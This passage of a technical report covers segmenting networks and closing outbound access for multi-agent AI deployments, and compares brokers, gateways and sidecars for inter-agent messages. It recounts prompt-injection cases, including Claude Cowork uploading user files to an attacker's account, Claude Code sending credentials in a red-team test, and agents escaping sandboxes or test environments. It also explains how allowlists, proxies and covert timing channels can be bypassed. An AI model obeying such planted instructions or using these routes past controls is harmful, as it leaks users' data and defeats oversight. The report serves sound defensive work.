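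Even filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not contain a faster worm. They covered 99.7% of the routes between networks and 98.9% of the routes between individual vulnerable computers. The few routes left open still let a worm that tried 100 addresses per second infect at least 18% of the vulnerable computers, however quickly the filters reacted.

Segmentation with a small gap can still be useful. Code-Red could try any address on the internet, and it had all day to find the open routes. Moore's filters also took effect only after somebody had detected the worm, whereas a default-deny firewall is already blocking the connection when the infection begins. The importance of position does carry over to the company. A rule at a point that all traffic has to cross protects more than the same rule on most of the individual agents.

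Content filters probably lose their advantage in multi-agent systems. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that changes its form with every copy would make content filtering no better than blocking addresses. Agents that reword a message before passing it on have the same effect.

### Segmentation in two organisations

Moore and colleagues studied filters against an outbreak in progress. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) examines permanent segmentation inside two real organisations, a university with 300 machines and a care provider with 238. Micro-segmentation divides a network into many small zones, each holding the machines that do one job for one application. One of the four authors worked for ditno, which sells micro-segmentation.

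The researchers compared the actual firewall rules after segmentation with a flat network in which every machine could contact every other.

| Measure | University | Care provider |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted connections, flat network | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Reduction in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Reduction in pairs connected by any route, direct or indirect | 5.6% | 27.3% |
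| Average hops on the shortest route (1 in the flat network) | 2.14 | 2.17 |

Segmentation removed about 95% of the direct connections, but almost any machine in the university could still reach almost any other through a third. This was mainly because a few management services, such as the login directory, backups and the servers that look up network names, have to connect to nearly everything. The care provider had fewer of these services and did better. These services create the relay problem in ordinary networks, although an attacker would have to take one over or find a way to send something through it.

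The attacker's chance of success at each hop determines which of the two percentages matters more. If it is 20%, a two-hop route succeeds only 4% of the time, so doubling the route's length helps the defender a lot. If it is 96%, the second hop lowers the chance only to 92%, so the 5.6% is closer to the real benefit.

For the university, Basta and colleagues also combined the firewall rules with a scan for vulnerable software and listed the ways an attacker could advance. Segmentation made the vulnerable software harder to reach but didn't repair it. The number of shortest attack paths fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, but the very shortest still took two steps. The average estimated risk that an attacker would compromise a machine fell by only 20%. On one machine, it fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

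The paper summarises its results as an improvement of 60 to 90%, which leaves out the 20% and the weak results on indirect routes. It also assumed the flat network, and nobody tested the calculations by attacking either organisation. Even so, the gap between direct and indirect connections comes straight from the firewall rules, and it is the finding most likely to apply to agents. The company's package store, its backups and the service that logs the agents in could all be such hubs.

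### What researchers have measured on agents

Niu and colleagues tested the first step of the calculation on a real model. They gave six copies of grok-4.3 36 invented tasks and measured how a false claim spread from one agent when each agent had two, four or five contacts. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of the first agent's contacts adopted the claim. This was one third of the contacts in every arrangement, so the number of new cases rose in proportion to the number of links, as the formula predicts. In 12 of the tasks, they let the claim spread until it stopped. The share of the other agents that adopted it was 20% with two contacts and 33% with either four or five. The experiment is small, and it concerns false claims, which may spread more readily than instructions to act.

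Removing links can also make agents less accurate. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each opinion is independently right 65% of the time and an agent goes with the majority, an agent in a team of 32 needs 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time. That may be more than a safe network allows. This conflict arises where agents check each other's answers, which most pairs of agents in the example company don't do.

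The available estimates for attacks are projections. Zhang and colleagues put their measured success rates into a model in which each agent contacts five others per cycle and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. The model placed the infection at 21 to 32 times the threshold for sustained spread. In the same formula, reducing contacts to one per cycle still leaves it at roughly 7 to 12 times the threshold, while keeping five contacts but cleaning half of the infected agents each cycle brings it to about 1.6 to 2.4 times. It falls below the threshold, to between 0.5 and 0.9 times, only with both changes. These figures are rough because the model assumes that all agents mix evenly, but they suggest that removing links will not do much for a company that takes weeks to notice an infected agent.

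Real groups of agents do not mix evenly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated agents that infect each other through the material they share. Of the agents infected early enough to spread the infection, 43% infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 62% of the new infections. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, so an engineer with limited time should start with whatever the other agents read most.

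*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) also found that well-connected agents matter most, in a different setting. The researchers simulated populations of 10,000 agents, using response patterns recorded from four older language models. Pairs of agents repeatedly tried to agree on a word. Once everyone used the same word, the researchers introduced agents that always used a different one and measured how many it took to convert the population. On the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, the median was 3% of the population when these agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

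They also found that, for most of the models, populations on sparse networks were easier to convert than fully connected ones, which counts against a simple rule that fewer links are safer. Sparse networks were probably easier to convert because the agents responded to their last five interactions, and one stubborn neighbour makes up more of what an agent sees when it has only four neighbours. Agreeing on a word is very different from obeying a malicious instruction, which may need only a single message. But for behaviour that spreads by repetition, a few open links could be worse than many, a problem that complete separation avoids.

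None of these studies measured how far an attack spread through a working group of agents with different permissions before and after segmenting the network. The closest is the coding-team experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which limited messages but did not segment the team. There are also no good figures for how quickly operators find and clean infected agents, or for how often agents running the same model fail on the same text. Without these figures, a company cannot confidently say which side of the threshold it is on. Reachability is easier to establish, because it requires only the firewall rules and an accurate list of what each shared service passes on.

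## How is outbound access closed by default and opened only where needed?

The example company's coding agents need only the code repository and the package store, so their zone is the easiest to close. The engineers start with a machine with no outbound access, then open a single route through the proxy. They put several controls on that route because any one of them may have a gap or be misconfigured.

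### Building the closed environment

Each coding agent runs its code in a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and processes but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder for a program to break out to the host. According to Anthropic's deployment documentation, a correctly configured virtual machine provides excellent isolation but has high performance overhead, while a container's isolation depends on its setup. Neither blocks network access on its own, so engineers have to remove the default internet connection and leave only the route to the proxy.

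The company runs its containers with Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines. A container in Kubernetes can connect to anything until an administrator adds a network policy that restricts it. The engineers' policy lets the coding agents connect only to the proxy. Separate networking software enforces these policies, and if the installed software does not support them, the policy has no effect even though Kubernetes accepts it. The engineers should therefore test the policy after every change by attempting a forbidden connection.

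A firewall outside the cluster applies nearly the same rule and lets only the proxy connect beyond the zone. The duplication is useful because different people control the two layers. A coding agent that deploys software might hold cluster credentials with permissions broad enough to rewrite the network policy, but it has no account on the firewall.

The proxy makes the outside requests and looks up the destinations' addresses, so the agents don't need to look up outside names. The engineers can give the coding zone a restricted name resolver (the service that turns domain names into addresses) that answers only lookups of the proxy's name. An ordinary resolver passes lookups on to outside servers, and the names in those lookups can carry data out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends designated, trusted resolvers for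 this reason.

Cloud networks also have paths that never cross the internet. Most clouds give each machine a metadata address, where its programs can fetch details about the machine and often temporary credentials for the cloud account. Private links connect a company's cloud network directly to a storage service or a business partner. Traffic on these paths doesn't pass through a firewall at the internet edge, so engineers have to block it close to the container. The proxy needs the same block, or an agent could use it to reach the metadata address.

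| Layer | What it can check | What it cannot check | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Whether the agent's programs have a network device and a route | The content of a permitted connection | Whoever starts it, or a program that breaks out to the host |
| Cluster network policy | Which container is connecting, to which address and port | Domains, accounts and content | Cluster administrators, and any agent with their permissions |
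| Outer firewall | Addresses and ports of traffic leaving the zone | Which agent asked the proxy to connect, and why | The network team |
| Proxy with an allowlist | The requested domain, or the full request if it decrypts | Traffic that takes another route | Whoever edits the allowlist |
| Restricted name resolver | Every name that a program looks up through it | Connections to a numeric address | The network team |
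| Blocks on metadata and private links | Connections to internal cloud addresses | The same service reached by an address nobody listed | Cloud account administrators |

### One permitted request and one refused

A policy for the coding zone can be short:

```
Network policy and firewall
  default            refuse
  coding agents      may connect to the proxy, port 8080
  proxy              may connect to the package store and
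                     the code repository, port 443

Name resolver
  default            refuse
  coding agents      may look up the proxy's name

Proxy
  default            refuse
  package store      download only
  code repository    read; write to the agent's own branch
  cloud metadata     refuse, whatever other rules permit
```

Suppose a coding agent needs a software library and runs an installer. The installer reads the proxy's address from its settings, looks it up and connects. The network policy permits the connection because it comes from a coding agent and goes to the proxy on the right port. The proxy finds the package store on its allowlist, decrypts the request, confirms that it is a download and opens its own connection. The firewall permits that connection because it comes from the proxy. The library returns along the same route without any layer checking whether it is malicious.

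Suppose the library's documentation contains an instruction to send a configuration file to an outside server, and the agent writes a script to do it. If the script uses the proxy, the proxy finds no matching entry and returns an error. A job log published by GitLab, which hosts code repositories and runs coding agents, contains such an error, a "403" reply from the proxy, though it was in response to an ordinary attempt to fetch code.

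The script might instead ignore the proxy and try to connect directly. The resolver will not resolve the outside server's name. If the script already has the numeric address, the network policy drops the connection. If somebody has deleted the policy by mistake, the firewall still blocks the connection, because it allows only the proxy to connect outside the zone.

### Filtering by address, domain or full request

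A filter based on IP addresses works for every kind of traffic without decrypting it. It suits fixed internal servers such as the package store, but works poorly for outside websites because their addresses change and often belong to a hosting company that serves many unrelated sites from the same machines.

A proxy can filter by domain instead. The program usually has to name the domain before encryption starts, so the proxy can check the name against its allowlist without reading anything else. If the domain is on the list, the proxy passes all traffic to and from it, whichever account the program uses.

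The proxy has to decrypt traffic to check more than this. Engineers install a certificate in the sandbox that makes programs there accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again for the destination. It can then permit downloads but refuse uploads, or permit only the company's account. But the proxy also handles every password and document in readable form, so a flaw in it does more harm. Programs that accept only the destination's own certificate also stop working.

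Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* shows why the extra check can be worth it. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine with a domain allowlist that included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. A third party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

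Anthropic added a decrypting proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that machine. The proxy runs there because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy, so the outer controls are still necessary.

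### Permitted domains with many customers

Any domain where strangers can open accounts, including the messaging platforms mentioned earlier, has the same weakness. If the allowlist includes a cloud storage provider, an attacker can rent storage there and tell the agent to upload to it. A domain filter cannot distinguish these uploads from the company's own backups. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, because permitting a domain permits every function the agent can reach through it.

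Allowlists for programmers can be very broad. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes an optional list of recommended domains, with about 170 entries that cover the main code hosts, dozens of package sites, and Amazon and Google storage, including a wildcard for Amazon's storage domains. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that people could use these destinations to take data out. An engineer who turns it on to fix one failed installation also allows access to every other destination on the list.

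Unlike ordinary software, an agent can reason about what else a permitted service will do for it (InfoQ, 2026). An internal package store reduces the number of outside domains that agents need to reach, but the store still has to fetch packages from somewhere, and OpenAI's models left their test environment through a service of this kind. For storage, it is better to permit only the company's own account, which normally requires a decrypting proxy or a restriction that the storage provider enforces.

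### How hard the control is to bypass

Two sandboxes with the same allowlist can differ greatly in how hard they are to bypass. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scheme for comparing sandboxes, divides a sandbox into seven layers, one of which is the network, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. These are the scores applied to outbound connections:

| Score | Enforcement | Example |
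|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An ordinary open connection |
| 1 | A program can ignore the control | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software enforces the control, and an operator could reconfigure it | A proxy that is the only route out |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and the program cannot undo it | A kernel rule that denies a process network access |
| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

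The difference between offering a proxy and requiring one is easy to miss. Operators often configure a proxy through an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start. Installers and browsers usually use it, so the proxy's logs fill with traffic and the setup appears to work. But a script written by the agent can ignore the variable, and if a direct route still exists, the script can bypass the proxy and its allowlist. Removing the direct route leaves the proxy as the only way out, so the allowlist applies to the script too.

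Engineers need a rule below the application layer, such as one in the kernel, to force traffic through a proxy, and they need the proxy to filter the requests. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, calls a proxy fundamentally weaker than a boundary enforced below the application layer. A proxy is easier to bypass, but a kernel rule cannot distinguish an upload to the company's account from an upload to an attacker's.

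The taxonomy recommends combining products and gives the combination the highest score that any of them has at each layer. This seems too generous, because the stronger product may not cover all of the agent's code. On GitLab's agent platform, for example, a project's setup script runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's score doesn't apply to it. GitLab says the data available to that script includes the access tokens of the user who started the job.

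The test for data theft has a similar weakness. According to TechRadar, a system passes if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Claude Cowork would probably have passed even when its files could leave through Anthropic's API, because nobody had to bypass anything. The taxonomy scores granularity separately, from 0 for no control to 3 for rules about individual resources, and that score would reveal the problem. TechRadar also notes that nearly all the scores for the 26 products come from documentation, not hands-on tests.

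### When the sandbox cannot start

Engineers also have to decide what happens if a control fails to start. The system can fail closed, which stops the work, or fail open, which lets the work continue without protection.

GitLab's agent jobs, which it calls flows, fail open by default. Flows use Anthropic's open-source sandbox software to check each network request against the allowlist. If that software is missing or lacks the operating-system privileges it needs, GitLab writes a warning in the job log and runs the flow anyway. The flow can then contact anything that its host machine can. GitLab says it does this so that flows continue to execute. But people rarely read the log of a job that succeeded, so a company could run flows for months without noticing that its allowlist is inactive.

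Administrators can choose a setting that makes the job fail instead, and individual projects cannot turn it off. However, GitLab documents that the setting checks only that a command with the sandbox's name is present and works. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script controls which program runs under that name, so the setting cannot guarantee isolation there. GitLab advises administrators to restrict outbound traffic where the jobs run, with a host firewall or a Kubernetes network policy. In the example company, those outer layers would still confine an agent to the proxy if it ran without a working sandbox.

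The question of who can change a control also applies inside the sandbox. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* records that the agent could overwrite the sandbox's settings file because it was in a folder the agent could write to. Overwriting it would not have affected a session already in progress. GitLab then moved such files to a folder the agent cannot change.

GitLab now lets administrators choose whether projects can add domains to the administrator's allowlist. Flexible mode allows these additions, while strict mode ignores them but still accepts extra blocks. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* explains that the usual approval process for code changes protects the project's policy file. This is a reasonable arrangement only if a person, rather than another coding agent, approves the changes.

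Start-up is particularly hard to secure. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in which its coding agent, Claude Code, processed material before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, a project could include a settings file with a command that ran automatically before the trust prompt appeared. Anthropic now delays reading such files until the user has agreed. Applying Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of checking every access, including during start-up, would have caught the gap.

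### How open real deployments are

The most detailed public evidence comes from IBM Research's *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes authorised attacks in 2025 on two proprietary products.

One of the systems tested was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed problems in code repositories. Anyone who could open an issue on a repository could hide instructions in the issue's text, and the assistant would read them once the repository's owner asked it to work on the issue. The developers had limited which commands the assistant could run, but some permitted commands could start other commands. The testers gained control of the container and connected from it to their own external server. The container also had access to internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of other users' repositories.

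The other product let customers build their own agents, with tools that ran Python code. Its container had no outbound restrictions. The testers also found data left over from earlier sessions, and internal service addresses in the container's settings.

Developers told the team in follow-up interviews that they had relied on the existing cloud infrastructure, which had hosted other applications without trouble. Its monitoring was set up to detect suspicious traffic from outside addresses, so it did not flag an agent's activity from a trusted internal service. The code assistant's developers also treated a user's request for help as consent to anything the agent did.

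Two products are too few to estimate how common these faults are. The testers also had the code and infrastructure diagrams for the code assistant, although they think a determined outsider could have inferred much of this. The result is still useful because the fault was basic. A default-deny rule for outbound traffic would have stopped the connection to the testers' server in both products, whatever commands the agent ran. It would not have stopped access to the internal storage unless the engineers had also blocked that path.

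Developers' computers may be more open than these servers. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists a sandbox for flows but none for agents in a code editor or on the command line. However, GitLab documents a separate local sandbox.

### What official bodies recommend

NVIDIA's red team lists network egress control as mandatory for coding agents, along with blocking them from writing files outside their workspace or changing their own configuration files. It wants these controls in the operating system so that they also cover scripts the agent writes. It recommends tight allowlists of destinations, human approval for any other connection, and company-wide blocks that individual users cannot override.

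The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, including CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The agencies warn that poor segmentation lets an attacker move from one agent's environment to others, and that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give agents access they should not have. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component used by a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on old permission decisions, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies go further than most vendors and say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

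The NCSC has since published interim advice, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC recommends denying network access by default where possible and permitting only the required connections. Where an allowlist is too coarse, a service-aware proxy can hold unusual requests until a person approves them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the NCSC wants operators to separate the agent's execution from its supporting infrastructure and from the model where they can.

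The NCSC also describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model running locally. An agent that uses a hosted model needs at least one outside connection, and Claude Cowork's files could leave through that connection. Few companies will run every agent offline, but it is a sensible option for the riskiest work, with tools and data downloaded in advance. The NCSC expects operators to be able to cut an agent's network access, and its connection to the model, immediately in an emergency.

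The US standards agency NIST has moved more slowly on agents. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes the agency's plans for sets of security controls, called overlays, that would cover single agents and multi-agent systems among other uses of AI. The overlays adapt NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, which already includes a control that denies network traffic by default and allows it by exception. An organisation that follows the catalogue therefore has little reason to wait for the agent overlays before closing outbound access.

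### Blocked work and approval fatigue

GitLab's experience suggests that a closed network can stop useful work. In June 2026, new projects with the default configuration could not start agent jobs when the sandbox was active. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), a change to the default setup required a type of connection that the sandbox's proxy did not support. GitLab rated the incident severity 2. Failures like this can tempt operators to choose a fail-open default.

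Blocked connections can also waste time without stopping the job. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes agents that kept trying to contact external tool servers blocked by the sandbox. Users struggled to distinguish these expected refusals from real errors, or to tell whether the job had succeeded. GitLab proposed skipping the unavailable servers. A clear message that policy blocked the connection would also help, because an agent that gets an unexplained error may keep looking for another way to connect.

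Allowlists need maintenance too. GitLab permits up to 500 domains in a list, and probably no one regularly reviews a list that long. Eykholt and colleagues found a related problem in OpenClaw, which has separate allowlists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which takes priority. A user can easily write a valid rule that does not do what they meant, and an automatic audit may not catch the mistake.

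The usual alternative to a closed network is to ask a person before each risky action. Anthropic's figures suggest that this works poorly. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, so the prompts rarely stopped anything. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also says that people paid less attention as they saw more prompts.

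Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets Claude Code read files and write inside the project folder but blocks the network by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that could do little harm. This is the best available evidence against the usability objection, but it comes from the vendor and covers only prompts. Anthropic does not report how many tasks failed because of a blocked connection, or how often users turned the sandbox off.

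Experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. That may be sensible for one agent, but nobody can watch 24 agents this way.

Anthropic also offers a model that approves actions in place of the user. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of overeager actions, and Anthropic recommends using it alongside a sandbox, not in place of one. Such a check is also weak when the instruction appears to come from the user. In a test in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included sending cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from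 Claude's own user, so nothing marked it as suspect, and the user had already agreed to it. Blocking the outside connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft.

These findings make some of the official advice difficult to apply literally. TechInformed reports that the six agencies list network egress among the actions that should require human approval. If the company's engineers required approval for every outbound connection, people would soon approve requests without reading them. NVIDIA's red team recognises this danger but still insists on a fresh approval each time an agent tries to exceed its limits, and rejects the common option of approving once and allowing all later attempts. Both recommendations are workable if the allowlist already covers routine work, because approval requests are then rare enough for people to read.

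Isolation can also make security teams' work harder. The monitoring software that many companies install on employees' computers cannot inspect activity inside the virtual machine around Claude Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring. In the example company, the proxy's logs would capture some of the missing activity, because every permitted outside connection passes through the proxy.

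A closed network seems to hinder the coding agents only modestly once the package store contains what they need. The ten reading agents still need the open web. The engineers can let them fetch pages and block uploads, but even the address of a requested page can carry some data out. It is safer to assume that anything a reading agent can read may leak, and to keep customer records, source code and passwords out of their zone.

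## How can agents exchange messages without an open network between them?

The example company's reading agents work in a zone without customer records, but some of what they read has to reach the agents that keep those records. Suppose a customer emails to say she has moved. A reading agent opens the email, and a records agent has to change the address. The firewall blocks direct connections between their zones, so the message has to go through a mediated channel.

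The channel has to identify the sender, check whether that sender may send this kind of message to this recipient, check the content, deliver the message and log the result. A coordinating agent, a broker, a gateway or a set of sidecars can do these jobs.

### A coordinating agent as the hub

In the hub design, the working agents connect only to a coordinating agent, which hands out tasks and collects results. Google Cloud's guidance on private networks for multi-agent systems uses this design, with a "root agent" that delegates work to specialised subagents.

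The reading agent sends the coordinator a sentence with the customer's number and new address. The coordinator's software identifies the calling agent by its login token. The coordinator's model reads the sentence, picks a records agent to handle it and writes that agent a new message. The harness logs both messages.

A language model makes the permission decision and checks the content. If the reading agent's summary includes a hostile instruction from the email, the coordinator may follow it, and the coordinator can contact every agent.

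The other agents also need proof that an order came from the coordinator. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* lists failing to verify the coordinator's identity as a common mistake, because any agent can then impersonate the coordinator. A hub is a convenient way to divide up work, but its messages should still pass through a separate check.

### A broker with queues

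A broker can be ordinary software with no model in it. The reading agent leaves its message in the broker's queue and the records agent collects it later, so neither connects to the other. For this exchange, each agent's firewall rules need only one entry, which allows it to connect to the broker.

*LLM-X* (2026) describes a message exchange of this kind for personal agents that negotiate with each other. Every message is a small structured record of a fixed type, such as an offer or an acceptance. A gateway in front of the exchange verifies the sender's identity token, checks the message against a schema (a definition of the fields and their allowed values) and limits how many messages the sender may submit. The exchange then delivers the message to one inbox, to everyone in the negotiation or to a chosen group, and keeps an audit log. For the change of address, the company would define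 a message type containing a customer number and an address, and allow reading agents to send it only to records agents.

Schema validation, which *LLM-X* counts as a defence against prompt injection, works for fields that accept only a number or a listed value, but a free-text field can still contain an instruction. The *LLM-X* tests do not show whether validation prevents injection. According to *CoordX Types* (2026), which describes a rival system, they measured delay and message volume with 5 to 12 agents, and the agents were simple Python programs, not language models.

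*CoordX Types* also objects that recipients must trust the exchange. The gateway checks a token when the message arrives, but *LLM-X* does not describe a signature on the message itself. An attacker who took over the broker could therefore alter or invent messages. In CoordX, senders sign their entries and every recipient verifies the signature. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) likewise stores the signature with the message. It is designed for agents that belong to different organisations, each of which keeps its own names, credentials and access policies. The queues hold messages while an agent restarts or moves to another machine.

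A broker that accepts any text for any recipient protects little, because it can relay messages between any agents the firewall separated.

### A gateway for agent protocols

Agents from different makers often communicate through shared protocols. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, lets an agent advertise its abilities on an "agent card" and accept tasks from other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects agents to tools. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that A2A provided no way to set or enforce rules about which agents may contact which. A gateway between the agents can add those rules.

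When the reading agent makes an A2A call to the records agent to request a change of address, the call goes to the gateway first. The gateway verifies the caller's identity, checks that reading agents may make this request (they may not request an export), checks the fields and forwards the call. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a thin proxy that checks the content of messages between negotiating agents. If an agent reveals its bid too early, for example, the proxy returns the message with an error that describes the violation, so the agent can correct it. The proxy logs every message and verdict.

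Tool calls raise a further question about authority. When a person asks a coordinator for something, the coordinator asks a records agent and the records agent calls a tool, whose permission should apply? *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a component between agents and tools that narrows the permission at each step. (The paper calls it a broker, but it works as a gateway.)

The person's login provides the initial permission. Each time one agent delegates to another, the gateway issues a new short-lived token, limited to the subtask and tied to the receiving agent's cryptographic identity. In the example, the records agent might get a token that covers one customer's address for five minutes. The gateway checks the token at every tool call, whatever the reason for the call, and records the chain of delegation in a tamper-evident log. Another agent cannot use a copied token, and cancelling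 a token also cancels those derived from it. A hijacked records agent could still change that one customer's address while its token is valid.

Like the web proxy, a gateway controls only the traffic that reaches it, so the company still needs the firewall rules that block agents from using any other route.

### A sidecar beside each agent

In August 2026, Tran and colleagues at the University of Chicago proposed a detailed sidecar design that separates writing the rules from applying them. A control plane, in a trusted zone that agents cannot reach, holds the company's policy. It sends each sidecar the access rules, labels for sensitive data, risk thresholds and a list of models approved for judging context, but takes no part in individual decisions.

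When the reading agent tries to send the new address, its sidecar intercepts the message. A classifier then selects one of two kinds of check based on the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk. Deterministic rules handle clear cases, covering access lists, tool permissions, network rules and rate limits.

Cases that depend on circumstances go to a context-aware check. It collects the agent's role, the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent actions, and judges whether the message fits its purpose. The sidecar then enforces one of four outcomes and logs the decision:

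| Outcome | How it might apply to the change of address |
|---|---|
| Allow | The message contains the customer number and the new address |
| Redact | The agent has added that the customer moved because of an illness, and the sidecar removes this |
| Deny | The agent addresses the message to a coding agent |
| Ask the user | The message also requests the merger of two customer accounts |

The design bases its idea of proper disclosure on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the roles of sender and recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, medical details may be appropriate in a health app but not in a restaurant booking. Tran and colleagues want to turn such norms into a function that runs at every hop and takes the sender, recipient, task and data labels as inputs.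 If the labels are correct, this check could be as predictable as a firewall rule. For free text, though, a model will often have to assign those labels, such as by deciding whether a sentence is medical.

An agent in the design starts with no right to send data to any agent, tool or outside service. Tran and colleagues borrow this off-by-default approach from network proposals of the 2000s. For each task, a trusted authority grants the agent a capability, which is a permission that the agent cannot forge. The capability specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose, and the authority can revoke it. A capability opens the path from reading agents to records agents for one kind of data during one task, whereas an ordinary allowlist would leave it open all day. Tran and colleagues do not say how narrow these permissions should be.

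Tran and colleagues propose this design but report no evaluation of it, so there are no attack rates, error rates or delays to compare with other designs. They also name several problems. Predefined rules suit a known set of agents, but agents often start sub-agents and adopt new tools while working. Each agent declares its own role and trust level when it registers, and the control plane uses these to set the agent's permissions. This seems risky because an attacker may have changed the agent's configuration. The company could take the role from its own deployment records instead.

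The sidecars check only outgoing traffic. Inside the company, this also protects recipients, because every internal sender has a sidecar. A supplier's agent doesn't have one, so no sidecar checks its messages. Tran and colleagues consider incoming messages much harder to check, since the sender supplies the information needed to judge them and may hide or fake it.

The four designs also differ in how much an attacker gains by taking over the component in the middle.

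| Design | What decides about a message | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | A language model | Give orders to every agent |
| Broker | Fixed rules | Read or drop any message, and forge messages unless senders sign them |
| Protocol gateway | Fixed rules and tokens, sometimes a model | Approve any call, and issue tokens if it is the issuer |
| Sidecar | Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | Send anything from one agent (the control plane would give access to all) |

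A company can combine brokers and sidecars. The example company could put a broker between zones, where a few message types are enough, and use sidecars for agents whose messages vary more.

### Trust zones at AWS and private networks at Google

The two large cloud providers publish guidance that combines these parts, with different priorities. AWS sorts agents by risk into public, internal operational and privileged tiers. The company's reading agents would be in the public tier and its records agents in the privileged one. Separate virtual networks or firewall groups keep the tiers apart, and every agent's endpoint lists the identities that may call it. AWS warns against relying on the network boundary alone, because any agent that can reach an endpoint could then give it instructions. In related guidance, AWS assigns its lowest maturity level to systems that trust messages from other agents.

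Google Cloud's approach starts with routing, mainly to keep traffic between agents and tools off the public internet. A network team controls a shared private network, and developers build agents in separate projects without permission to change that network. A default-deny rule limits where agents may connect.

Some traffic in Google's design never crosses that network. Agents on Google's managed platforms can call each other over Google's infrastructure, where the customer's firewall rules do not apply and control depends on identity permissions and Google's service perimeter. The proxy that verifies callers' identities covers traffic entering a cluster of containers, but not traffic between agents inside it. Google's sample settings also exempt private addresses and one platform's domain from the web proxy, so many calls between agents would bypass the web proxy too.

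| | AWS trust zones | Google Cloud private networking |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Which agents may instruct which | Which route the traffic takes |
| Network control | Separate networks or firewall groups per tier | Shared private network with default-deny egress |
| Identity control | Permitted callers listed at each agent's endpoint | Permission to invoke each service, and an identity proxy at the cluster's edge |
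| Gap to watch | Checking for new paths between tiers needs custom rules | Some calls between agents bypass the customer's network |

A private network keeps outsiders from connecting, but the misled reading agent is already inside, so AWS's tiers address the example company's problem more directly. Google's division between network administrators and developers is still worth copying, because it stops the people who build an agent from opening a network connection for it.

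### Why fixed fields are safer than free text

The rules so far determine which agents may send messages, and the form of a message limits how much harm a permitted sender can do with it.

A message that consists of one choice among 1,024 values carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. At 100 messages an hour, the content can carry up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, per hour. A free-text message of 200 characters, each from a set of 64 symbols, can carry 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, so 100 of them can carry 15,000 bytes, 120 times as much. Ordinary prose contains far less information than this, but an attacker can encode data more densely.

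If the customer table holds 5 million bytes, it would take about two weeks to leak through the free texts at these rates, and more than four and a half years through the fixed values. Small secrets are harder to protect. A 256-bit key fits into 26 of the fixed messages, so it could leak in about 15 minutes.

The bound covers only message content, but timing can also carry information. If an agent can choose which second of a 36-second window to send each message in, and the recipient can observe the choice, each message carries about five more bits, which adds about 65 bytes an hour. A broker can remove most of this extra capacity by delivering messages at fixed intervals.

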